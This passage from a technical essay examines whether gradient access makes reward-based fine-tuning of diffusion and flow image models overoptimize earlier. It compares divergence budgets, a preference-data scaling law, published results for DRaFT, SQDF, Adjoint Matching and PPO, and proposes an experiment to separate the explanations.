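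Perfect training would also make path divergence equal image divergence. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that the exact optimum of reward minus a path penalty leaves those relative probabilities unchanged and produces images from the reward-tilted distribution. Its objective lets training change the distribution of the initial noise as well as the denoising steps, but most methods, including DPOK, keep that distribution fixed. The result then requires what *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) calls a memoryless sampler, which adds so much noise during denoising that the finished image is independent of the initial noise. A run that stops early, as any run must to avoid overoptimization, has no such guarantee, and its path divergence exceeds its image divergence by an unknown amount.

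The problem is worse for flow models, whose usual sampler is deterministic after the initial noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, convert it to a noisy sampler so that reinforcement learning can explore. In theory, the conversion leaves the starting model's distribution of images unchanged at every step. The divergence of one step of length $\Delta t$ at time $t$ is

$$\frac{\Delta t}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma(1-t)}{2t} + \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)^2 |v - v_0|^2$$

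where $v$ and $v_0$ are the velocities from the tuned and starting models. Take $t=0.5$, $\Delta t=0.1$ and velocities that differ by a distance of 1. The step costs 0.11 nats at $\sigma=1$, 5 nats at $\sigma=0.1$ and 500 nats at $\sigma=0.01$. The weights haven't changed at all. Without noise, each model's next array is a single point, the points differ, and the divergence is infinite.

A DRaFT run through a deterministic chain therefore has an infinite path divergence after its first update, while a DDPO run has a finite one. Researchers could compare the two tuned models by running both through the same noisy sampler, but they would then be measuring divergence under a sampler for which one of the models was never tuned. Flow-GRPO has a milder version of this mismatch, because it trains with 10 denoising steps and generates the final images with 40.

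The divergence between finished images is usually finite even for a deterministic sampler. If the sampler is invertible, one can run the tuned model's images backwards through the starting model and compare the resulting noise with ordinary Gaussian noise. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) uses the fact that the divergence is the same for the noise as for the images. This divergence is a natural budget for searches over initial noise. A random search over 400 noise arrays uses 5.0 nats, and so does moving every array by the same vector of length 3.2, which is only 2.5% of a typical array's length in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Gradient ascent moves each array differently, so its divergence also depends on how much closer together it brings the arrays. For a fast generator that isn't invertible, the divergence for the noise is an upper bound on the divergence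 for the images.

Calculating the divergence after training is much harder because it requires the probability of each image under both models. For a deterministic flow, that means tracking how the flow stretches and compresses volumes, which *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (2025) calls intractable. *Scores as Actions* (2024) gives an upper bound based on the difference between the two models' drifts, but the bound contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate a value in nats. The divergence may also be infinite. This happens if tuning makes a generator return the same picture every time, because the continuous starting distribution gave that exact picture a probability of zero. *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* proves that its training method converges to a single output in this way without regularization.

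A path penalty can still be useful within one method. In Flow-GRPO, training with a well-chosen penalty preserved image quality and reached about the same reward as training without it, but took longer. With PickScore as the reward, training without the penalty kept image quality but made the images for each prompt look alike. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than stop training early, but Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like early stopping for language models. The difference could come from diversity, which a gold score for single answers doesn't measure.

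### How many nats the preference data can support

Even where the divergence is known, a developer has to decide how much to allow. The 2026 scaling law of Aouad and colleagues ties that decision to the amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \ln M\}}$$

The law comes from a simple model of choosing among responses. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A share $p$ of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. Nobody knows the rewards when choosing which pairs to compare, and the starting policy doesn't depend on the rewards either. Under these assumptions, every policy within the budget satisfies

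$$\text{true gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with $K$ is the ceiling that the Gaussian shift reached. The other part comes from counting the responses that the data cover. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the data contain no information about any other responses, so no method can do better than finding the best of about $2pM$ normal draws.

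Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that nearly reaches this limit. It contains a comparison of every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which ranks them completely, and the policy picks a high-ranked response that fits the prompt. The logarithm of $\sqrt{M}$ is half the logarithm of $M$, so the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ when both the data and the budget are large. Random labelling errors lower the guaranteed gain but don't change the form of the law.

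The law implies very slow returns to data. If $p=1$, the ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law by training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from their 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they took the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any $n$ up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, these are the shares of variance that each formula explained:

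| Growth of peak gold gain with $M$ | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | 99.2% |
| $\ln M$ | 99.0% |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 80.3% |
| $M$ | 57.1% |

The data rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. They hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from $\ln M$, because $\ln M$ only doubles over the range tested and the two curves have nearly the same shape there, though $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's preference, the fit fell to about 95%, and for the smallest proxy $\ln M$ did slightly better. Each fit had a free intercept and slope, so it tested the shape of the curve but not the size of the gain the theory predicts.

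On this basis, Aouad and colleagues recommend setting $K$ near $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget doesn't make full use of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Doubling the data would raise the recommended budget by 0.69 nats. For best-of-n, where $K$ is close to $\ln n - 1$, that means doubling $n$ too.

The absolute size of the budget is harder to set because nobody has measured $p$. With 300,000 comparisons, $\ln(pM)$ is 12.6 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt, and 5.7 nats if one in a thousand is. Aouad and colleagues' experiment doesn't determine the size, because they fitted the height of the peak against $M$ but not the budget at which it occurred. Their best-of-n sampling also reached at most 8.0 nats, so it couldn't have tested a budget of 12.6.

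The theory also predicts that true reward plateaus, whereas in real experiments it declines. The theory's ideal proxy is the best estimate of each response's true reward given the data. Average proxy reward therefore equals average true reward for any policy that uses only the data, and extra nats neither raise nor lower true reward. A decline requires a reward model that is systematically wrong about responses unlike its training data, and the theory doesn't include such errors. It represents a neural network's ability to generalize between similar responses only through the single number $p$.

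The upper limit holds however the policy was trained, so under these assumptions gradient access can't raise the true reward attainable from the same comparisons. As a stopping rule, though, $\ln(pM)$ suits optimizers that gain a lot of reward per nat. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 samples, the score-function run has gained only 3.2 standard deviations at 10 nats, while the pathwise run has gained 4.5. Stopping both at 10 nats would leave the score-function run well short of the limit set by the data.

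### Other ways to match optimizers

The Gaussian example shows how much the choice of budget matters. In this table, the three optimizers have almost the same proxy gain.

| Measure | Pathwise | Score-function | Best-of-60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Chi-squared divergence | $5\times10^8$ | $2\times10^{17}$ | 30,000 |
| Transport distance | 4.5 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
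| Standard deviation of proxy scores | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Samples needed | 10 | 1,000 | 60,000 per output |

Chi-squared divergence is the average squared deviation of $\pi/\pi_0$ from 1 under the starting model. Squaring gives heavy weight to outputs that became much more likely. The divergence equals $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ for best-of-n without ties and $e^{\delta^2}-1$ for the shift. This difference explains the large gap between two methods with equal KL divergence.

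*Correlated Proxies* argues for this measure because it gives a guarantee about true reward. Express both rewards in standard deviations and let $\rho$ be their correlation under the starting model. The part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with true reward has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no optimizer can gain more than $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$ from it. Therefore

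$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}}{\rho}$$

Suppose that $\rho=0.9$ and proxy scores are normally distributed. The guaranteed true gain is 0.59 for best-of-4 and 0.66 for best-of-16, but it is slightly negative for best-of-64, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. Chi-squared divergence thus limits how far one can optimize and still be sure of an improvement, knowing only how well the proxy does on ordinary outputs. This limit is very conservative, since best-of-n often keeps improving true quality well past $n=64$.

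Transport distance avoids the infinite values that KL divergence can take with deterministic samplers, and it stays finite even if a generator collapses to one picture. The usual version, Wasserstein-2, is the smallest root-mean-square distance that outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* and *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) both limit Wasserstein-2 through a bound calculated from the two models' velocities.

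A budget based on how far the outputs moved depends on how distance is measured. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, darkening a 512-pixel-square picture by 0.05 everywhere moves it a Euclidean distance of 44. Painting an extra finger into a patch 20 pixels square, changing each colour value there by 0.5, moves it 17. A perceptual distance such as LPIPS compares features from a neural network instead of pixels, so it comes closer to how different the pictures look. But if the network doesn't detect a flaw, an optimizer can introduce that flaw without using any of the budget.

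Comparing optimizers at the same proxy reward shows which one leaves the better generator if training stops at that score. Harmless drift doesn't affect the comparison, which works for any sampler and doesn't require probabilities. But runs with different KL penalties can reach the same proxy reward with different quality or variety, so the penalties have to match too.

A developer who needs many different pictures for one prompt would instead fix a minimum level of diversity and ask which optimizer gives the best quality above it. Diversity has to be measured in the pictures themselves rather than in their scores. In the table, best-of-n's outputs still vary as much as before in the other 999 directions, even though its scores have the narrowest spread.

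Equal compute is the right basis for comparison when hardware is fixed, and it can reverse a ranking made at equal KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a method called rewind-and-repeat, which draws outputs until one scores above a threshold. If 1 output in 100 passes the threshold, the method takes 100 draws on average. By the reward model's scores, its selected outputs beat a fresh draw from the starting model 99.5% of the time, at a divergence of 4.6 nats. Best-of-100 wins 99.0% of the time at 3.6 nats. Rewind-and-repeat therefore gets more proxy reward at equal compute, even though best-of-n gets more at equal divergence. Total compute also depends on how many outputs people will need, because a tuned generator is trained only once, whereas best-of-n makes $n$ draws for every output it returns.

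## Whether gradient access itself causes earlier overoptimization

Matching optimizers by proxy reward is also the best way to find out whether the gradient itself does harm. The claim that the gradient costs quality which early stopping can't recover needs four premises:

1. Pathwise optimizers raise the proxy reward faster than sampling-based ones.
2. They reach outputs that sampling would practically never draw.
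3. The reward model overrates those outputs more than ordinary ones.
4. Quality is therefore lower at equal proxy reward.

### Faster gains in proxy reward

In most training runs, reward backpropagation raises the reward faster than reinforcement learning does. When the reward is smooth, pathwise gradients vary much less between samples than policy-gradient estimates. DRaFT and AlignProp, which use pathwise gradients, needed far fewer reward queries than DDPO, which uses reinforcement learning. Kang, Lee and colleagues found the same ordering in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025). When they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic predictor, DRaFT and ReFL reached high scores that DDPO never matched.

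Gradient access usually speeds up optimization, but it may not when the gradient has to pass through many denoising steps. *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes the instability of such methods to noisy gradients. Kang and colleagues ran into instability with only a few steps. To score half-finished images, they had to predict the finished ones. Predicting in two denoising steps trained the generator better than predicting in one, but using four made training unstable. Wang and colleagues address the instability by replacing the true backward pass with a surrogate that keeps the gradient bounded. In some of the noise searches, random search also beat the gradient methods on the reward they were all optimizing.

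### Outputs that sampling would not draw

The second premise holds for best-of-n, which can make any kind of output at most $n$ times as likely. It is much less convincing for reinforcement learning, which draws each batch from a policy that earlier updates have changed. Suppose a reward model scores bright pictures higher, and each round of training raises the average brightness by half a standard deviation. A picture six standard deviations brighter than the original average starts out with a one-in-a-billion chance of being drawn. After twelve rounds, a picture that bright is average, although no round depended on drawing a picture that was rare under the policy at that point.

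Reinforcement learning can't easily find a flaw that has no upward slope leading to it. But the pathwise gradient is zero on flat ground too, so an isolated spike in the reward would usually escape both methods. The gradient's advantage is in finding errors that change over very short distances. Suppose that the reward model's error is a wave along some direction, repeating over a distance $L$, and that the sampler adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging over the noise multiplies the height of the wave by

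$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/L^2}$$

When the reward is averaged over Gaussian noise, a wave in it that repeats every ten standard deviations keeps 82% of its height, while one that repeats every two keeps only 0.7%. Reinforcement learning optimizes this averaged reward, so the finer error has almost no effect on it.

This apparent difference between the two kinds of optimizer seems to come from the sampler rather than from access to the gradient. Tighkhorshid and colleagues describe something close to it when they contrast comparing several sampled paths with following the local derivative along one deterministic path. But a pathwise optimizer that runs through the same noisy sampler also climbs the averaged reward, because its gradient has the same expectation. It follows the finer wave only when the sampler is deterministic, as it usually is in reward backpropagation. A developer could therefore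 address the exposure by changing the sampler, without giving up the gradient.

### Errors on unusual outputs

There are good reasons to believe the third premise. Preference data mostly come from the starting model, so a reward model has little training data on outputs unlike that model's. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) add in *Adjoint Matching* that reward models, as neural networks, are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to produce a wrong answer.

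But reward models also make many errors on ordinary outputs. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that most reward models trained on large sets of human choices predict at most 65% to 70% of new choices correctly. Disagreement between people accounts for some of the errors, but probably not all of them. Random search caused "verifier hacking" using only images that the generator could already produce. The aesthetic predictor never receives the prompt, so it will overrate an attractive picture of the wrong animal, however common such pictures are.

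If a reward model's harmful errors occur on common outputs, an optimizer can exploit them without moving far from the initial model, so access to rare outputs matters less. Reward models differ in how their errors divide between common and rare outputs, so the third premise could hold for some but not others.

### Quality at equal proxy reward

The fourth premise is the one that matters to a developer, and only comparing methods at the same proxy reward can test it. Its best support is the noise searches on SDXL-Turbo, where ORIGEN and ZeNOVA reached almost the same ImageReward score but very different PickScores. But those searches optimized one image at a time, and ORIGEN behaved quite differently in another paper.

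For training, the most relevant curves come from Kang and colleagues, who plotted held-out scores and diversity against the aesthetic score as it rose. The held-out scores were ImageReward and HPSv2, which both take the prompt into account, and diversity was the average distance between pairs of images. DRaFT and ReFL lost a great deal on all of these measures at high aesthetic scores. DDPO never reached those scores, so it can't be compared there, but its diversity collapsed rapidly at lower ones. That collapse would be surprising if the gradient were the main cause of the damage.

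PPO beat backpropagation on FID in the distillation experiments of Tighkhorshid and colleagues, but without a matched proxy reward, we can't tell from this result whether gradient access itself causes earlier overoptimization.

### The case against blaming the gradient

One objection to the four-premise argument is that the pathwise and score-function estimators have the same expected value on the same noisy chain. With small enough steps, two runs that follow the same average gradient should take nearly the same route, though one will be noisier.

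The second fact concerns where the runs end. Suppose that both optimizers maximize proxy reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\alpha$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Define the reward-tilted distribution as

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting $r(y) = \alpha\ln(Z\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y))$ into the objective gives

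$$J(\pi) = \alpha\ln Z - \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The objective therefore has a single optimum, which doesn't depend on how the optimizer estimates its gradient. If two images start out equally likely and have proxy rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum gives the higher-reward one a probability of 73% at $\alpha=1$ and 99.3% at $\alpha=0.2$.

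On this view, a lasting difference in quality between the two families must arise because one run lacks the penalty, one uses a biased gradient, or the two stopped at different points.

This argument is strong, but it implies only that the two optimizers should finish in the same place, which may be a bad one. At $\alpha=0.2$, the penalty gives little protection if the second image scores well only because of a flaw. The argument also assumes that the network can represent the tilted distribution and that training doesn't get stuck before reaching it. Finally, it leaves out the noise that keeps a score-function run with a fixed step size jittering around the optimum, which may lower quality. In the Gaussian example with a penalty in all directions, this jitter made the sampling-based optimizer the worse of the two.

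### Why training without a penalty must collapse

Most of the early runs of DRaFT, AlignProp and DDPO had no penalty ($\alpha=0$). Jena and colleagues prove that the optimum is then a single image for each prompt, or several if they tie for the highest reward. This is because the average reward reaches its maximum only when all the probability is on the highest-reward images. They point out that the proof makes no assumption about the algorithm, so it applies to both DDPO and DRaFT.

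The proof also explains why Clark and colleagues couldn't prevent collapse by randomly switching off 95% of the aesthetic predictor. The predictor, averaged over the random choices, is still a fixed reward with its own best image. Collapse would happen whether the generator was exploiting broad preferences or narrow flaws, so the failure of dropout is little evidence for either.

Jena and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is unavoidable when training maximizes expected reward, and that faulty reward models aren't the reason. This is true if reward hacking means a loss of diversity, as they use the term. A perfect reward model would cause the same loss of diversity, but average quality would be at its highest. Quality can fall only if the reward contains errors. The proof also covers only the end of optimization, so it doesn't show which optimizer overoptimizes first.

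Their remedy, annealed importance guidance, leaves the tuned weights alone and changes how the generator uses them. At each denoising step it mixes the predictions of the original and tuned models:

$$s_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma(t)\,s_0 + (1-\gamma(t))\,s_\theta$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_\theta$ are the directions in which the two models would move the noisy image. The weight $\gamma$ falls from 1 at the noisiest step to 0 at the last, so the original model determines the broad composition and the tuned model adds the detail.

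They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, a larger generator, after tuning each with DRaFT-1 on PickScore or HPSv2. With PickScore, mixing gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than either a KL penalty during training or scaling down the adapter. With HPSv2, the advantage was smaller. In a study with 36 people and over 1,500 votes, participants preferred the mixed images to plain DRaFT images for both diversity and quality, and the mixed images matched the prompt no worse.

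So the same gradient-trained weights can produce better or worse pictures at a given reward, depending on which model runs the early steps. DRaFT-1 trains through only the last step, but every step uses the same weights, so the early steps evidently lost diversity as a side effect. This kind of damage can occur without a precise search for the reward model's errors.

A KL penalty during training was harder to use, and each setting took 32 GPU-hours to try. With PickScore as the reward, a strength of 10 gave good SDXL images but broke Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did best at 0.1. The same $\alpha$ can therefore have very different effects on two generators, which is another reason to keep the generator fixed when comparing optimizers.

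### Gradient training with a penalty

If the missing penalty is the whole problem, adding one to a pathwise method should remove it. Kang and colleagues built such a method, SQDF, short for soft Q-based diffusion fine-tuning. It takes a noisy image $x_t$, performs one denoising step with fresh noise, and predicts the finished image from the result. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\gamma^{t-1}\,r(\hat{x}_0(x_{t-1})) + \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\,|\,x_t)\big)\right]$$

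where $\hat{x}_0$ is the predicted image. The gradient passes through the reward model, the prediction and the single step, so it never travels through the whole chain. The discount $\gamma$, a constant below 1 here, gives less weight to the early, noisy steps, where $t$ is large. A consistency model, a network trained to jump from a noisy image straight to a clean one, makes the prediction. SQDF also keeps a store of earlier images to train on again.

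SQDF's loss only approximates the objective with the tilted optimum. If a half-finished image is equally likely to become a picture with reward 0 or a picture with reward 1, its exact value at $\alpha=0.2$ is $0.2\ln((1+e^5)/2)$, or 0.86. SQDF instead uses the reward of one predicted picture, which may be a blend of the two pictures and could score almost anything.

When Kang and colleagues used HPSv2 as the proxy, SQDF had the highest held-out scores and diversity at equal proxy reward. They then added KL penalties of various strengths to DDPO and DRaFT. SQDF still had a better trade-off on most measures, so a KL penalty alone doesn't explain its advantage over DRaFT.

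They also ran an experiment that limited how many aesthetic scores the optimizers could query. SQDF and an earlier pathwise method, SEIKO, trained a differentiable proxy on those scores and optimized the proxy, while PPO used the scores directly. All three had a KL penalty. The aesthetic score counts as a gold reward for the two pathwise methods in this experiment because their proxy was trained on it. The table gives means over three runs, with standard deviations for the first two columns, and includes both versions of each pathwise method.

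| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward (held out) | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 ± 0.45 | −1.35 ± 1.30 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.80 ± 0.11 | −1.69 ± 0.64 | 0.24 |
| SEIKO-UCB | 7.49 ± 0.18 | −1.08 ± 0.96 | 0.32 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | 7.87 ± 0.11 | 1.14 ± 0.08 | 0.53 |
| SQDF-UCB | 7.87 ± 0.15 | 1.10 ± 0.12 | 0.54 |

PPO, which doesn't use the reward gradient, gained the least reward and had a very poor ImageReward score. SQDF, which does use it, gained the most and had a good score. SEIKO also uses the gradient and did about as badly as PPO. The PPO average is rough, and all of these results come from the paper that introduced SQDF, so there was every reason to tune that method well. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that gradient access by itself causes earlier overoptimization.

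The discount seems important to the method. Without it, SQDF eventually reached a higher aesthetic score but lost much of its prompt alignment and diversity. Removing the store of old images had a smaller effect, raising the aesthetic score from 7.87 to 8.06 and lowering DreamSim diversity from 0.58 to 0.56.

### Adjoint Matching

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues start from a subtler problem with the penalty, which in a diffusion model usually compares the tuned and original models given the same initial noise. Suppose that half the noise arrays lead to a picture with reward 0 and the other half to one with reward $\ln 3$, with nothing random afterwards. At $\alpha=1$ the tilted distribution would produce the second picture 75% of the time. But training can't change how often each noise array is drawn, and changing which picture an array leads to would make the penalty infinite, so each picture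 still appears 50% of the time. Two runs with the same $\alpha$ can therefore have different optima if their samplers differ.

The solution is the memoryless sampler, whose finished images don't depend on the initial noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that, among the samplers they consider, the model must be trained with the memoryless noise schedule if it is to produce the tilted distribution under any schedule used afterwards, including sampling without added noise.

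Adjoint Matching carries the reward's gradient backwards along each sampled path and trains the model to move in the resulting direction. The backward pass goes through the original model's steps and omits the terms that involve the changes made by tuning. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) notes that the result is generally not the true pathwise gradient but has the same optimum. A biased gradient therefore needn't lead to a lasting difference if the bias disappears at the optimum, as it does here. Nothing ensures that it will for a truncated method such as DRaFT-1.

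Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tuned a flow model on ImageReward, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that plays the role of $1/\alpha$. Each method had roughly the same training time. These are the results when the tuned models generate images without added noise:

| Method | ClipScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 28.32 | 18.15 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
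| ReFL | 30.06 | 19.07 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 19.37 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.07 | 19.45 | 24.06 | 36.53 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.41 | 19.57 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.65 | 19.76 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

All three quality scores are held-out rewards, and every method in the table raised all of them. Compared with DRaFT-1, Adjoint Matching at the larger $\lambda$ had a clearly better PickScore and far more diversity, while the difference in HPSv2 was within the standard error. Both methods use the reward model's gradient, so gradient access can't explain the differences between them. The comparison also included a version of DPO that used only reward values. It ended slightly below the untuned model on all three quality scores, so it hadn't optimized enough to be informative.

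However, the theory doesn't fully explain these results. At $\lambda=1{,}000$, an increase of 0.01 in ImageReward multiplies an image's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. At $\lambda=12{,}500$ the factor is $e^{125}$. The exact tilted distribution would therefore contain almost no variety for a given prompt, but the tuned models had plenty, so they were almost certainly far from their optimum when training stopped. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues criticize DRaFT for relying on early stopping, but their own method seems to have relied on it too, though with less sensitivity to exactly when training stopped.

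### What remains in a common form

It would be easier to say what separates these methods if they all had the same loss. *Reward Score Matching* shows that DRaFT, ReFL, SQDF, Adjoint Matching, PPO and GRPO can all take the form

$$\mathbb{E}\left[C_1\left(|s_\theta-(s_0+\Psi)|^2 + C_2\,|s_\theta-s_{\text{old}}|^2\right)\right]$$

As before, $s_0$ and $s_\theta$ are the original and tuned models' directions, and $s_{\text{old}}$ is the direction before the latest round of updates. The correction $\Psi$ points towards higher reward. Training pulls the tuned model towards the original direction plus this correction, while $C_2$ keeps it close to $s_{\text{old}}$. The coefficients $C_1$ and $C_2$ can vary between denoising steps. Written this way, the methods differ in only three ways.

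The methods differ most in how they estimate $\Psi$. Some use the reward's derivatives, and others use reward values, which give a much noisier estimate. Methods that score a predicted image, such as ReFL and SQDF, are biased at the early denoising steps, where the prediction is poor. DRaFT-K scores the finished image, which avoids that bias, but it applies no correction before the last $K$ steps.

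The second difference is how much weight each denoising step gets. Many pathwise methods give most of the weight to late steps, where predictions are reliable, while the better score-function methods reduce the weight of late steps, where their estimates are noisiest. This may matter a lot for overoptimization, because early steps settle a picture's composition and late steps settle its detail. A typical pathwise run therefore pushes the model mostly towards changes in texture, and the reward model may have quite different flaws in judging texture than in judging composition. A comparison of DRaFT-1 with a GRPO variant could then produce different overoptimization curves even if gradient accuracy had no effect.

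Finally, PPO and GRPO limit how far each update can move the model, through $C_2$ and clipping, and most pathwise methods don't.

*Reward Score Matching* also tests changes to the weighting. For pathwise methods, the researchers replaced the gradient at a predicted image with the gradient at the finished one, and stopped reducing the weight of early steps. For score-function methods, they used more samples on the steps that needed them. Both changes raised the proxy reward faster, and the reward gained for a given distance from the original model stayed about the same or improved. Evidently, the proxy reward can rise much faster without a larger departure from the original model. However, this distance doesn't measure image quality, and the researchers say that their changes don't eliminate reward hacking.

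Sampling-based methods also need protection against reward hacking. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that includes a KL penalty towards the pretrained model specifically to prevent it.

### Three hypotheses and their curves

The claim that the gradient causes earlier overoptimization can mean three things, and each predicts a different plot of true quality against proxy reward.

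Under the *speed* hypothesis, both optimizers follow the same curve, but the pathwise optimizer moves along it faster. Given enough updates, reinforcement learning would pass the same peak and overoptimize just as badly.

Under the *reach* hypothesis, both optimizers also follow a single curve, but reinforcement learning stalls at some proxy reward while the pathwise optimizer continues. Reinforcement learning then looks safer only because it can't reach the part of the curve where overoptimization occurs.

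Under the *direction* hypothesis, the pathwise optimizer raises the proxy reward in ways that improve the output less, so its outputs are worse than the other method's even at the same proxy reward.

An invented curve, $h = p - p^2/4$, can illustrate all three hypotheses, where $p$ is the proxy gain and $h$ is the quality gain. For the direction hypothesis, the pathwise optimizer follows $h = p - p^2/3$ instead.

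| Hypothesis | Quality gain at $p=1.5$, pathwise | Quality gain at $p=1.5$, reinforcement learning | Highest $p$, pathwise | Highest $p$, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.94 | 0.94 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Reach | 0.94 | 0.94 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Direction | 0.75 | 0.94 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If speed is the only difference, a developer can stop the pathwise run at $p=2$ and get the full gain of 1. The same is true under the reach hypothesis, where gradient access is an advantage because reinforcement learning never achieves a gain above 0.94. Under the direction hypothesis, no stopping rule can get a gain above 0.75 from the pathwise run.

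The hypotheses can all be true at once. A pathwise optimizer could be faster, go further and follow a slightly lower curve, so a useful experiment would measure the size of each effect.

### An experiment that would separate them

The experiment needs one generator, one noisy sampler, and proxies trained on a gold model's labels, as in the language-model experiments of Gao and colleagues. The generator should have few enough denoising steps that the full backward pass fits in memory, which removes the need for truncation. Five kinds of run would then cover the explanations discussed above:

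| Run | Gradient | Sampler in training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pathwise | Full backward pass | Noisy |
| Noisy pathwise | Full backward pass plus added noise | Noisy |
| Plain score-function | Rewards minus their mean, no clipping | Noisy |
| DRaFT-1 | Last step only | Deterministic |
| PPO | Clipped, with standardized rewards | Noisy |

The most important addition is the noisy pathwise run, which keeps the pathwise gradient's average direction but makes each estimate as noisy as the score-function one. The noise should come from a second batch of images whose rewards have been shuffled among the samples for each prompt. The score-function gradient computed from this batch averages zero, because the shuffled rewards are unrelated to the images, but its scatter is nearly the same as the real estimate's. In the linear example with 1,000 dimensions, the variance from one sample would be about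 1,000, compared with 1,001 for the real estimate. Ordinary random noise in the weights would not reproduce this scatter, because the score-function estimate is much noisier in some directions than in others.

Once the noise matches, Adam's rescaling also affects both runs alike.

Each run would save checkpoints at equal increments of proxy reward and continue well past the peak in gold reward, or until the proxy stopped rising. If the clean pathwise curve lay below both the noisy pathwise and the plain score-function curves, an accurate gradient would itself be harmful. If those three curves coincided and only DRaFT-1 lay lower, the cause would be truncation or the deterministic sampler, which one more run could distinguish. If the noisy pathwise and score-function curves lay below the clean one, the cause would be estimator noise. If the score-function curve differed from the noisy pathwise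 curve, the cause must be something other than bias or variance, because the two estimators have almost the same mean and variance.

A second set of runs would add a KL penalty at several strengths and continue until the scores settled. At each strength, the clean pathwise and plain score-function runs should end at nearly the same proxy reward, gold reward and diversity, if their learning rates fall low enough to make the noise negligible. A persistent gap would contradict the argument from the shared optimum, or at least show that real networks don't get close enough to that optimum for it to matter.

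The experiment doesn't require a large generator. Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained theirs on 64-pixel images in about 4 GPU-hours. Suppose that gold reward at a given proxy reward varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. With eight seeds for each kind of run, a gap of 0.05 between two curves would equal two standard errors. Forty runs of that length would take about 160 GPU-hours, though the noisy runs would need to be much longer to reach the same proxy reward. The experiment should also use several proxies trained on different samples of the labels, because a single proxy might have flaws that suit one of the optimizers.
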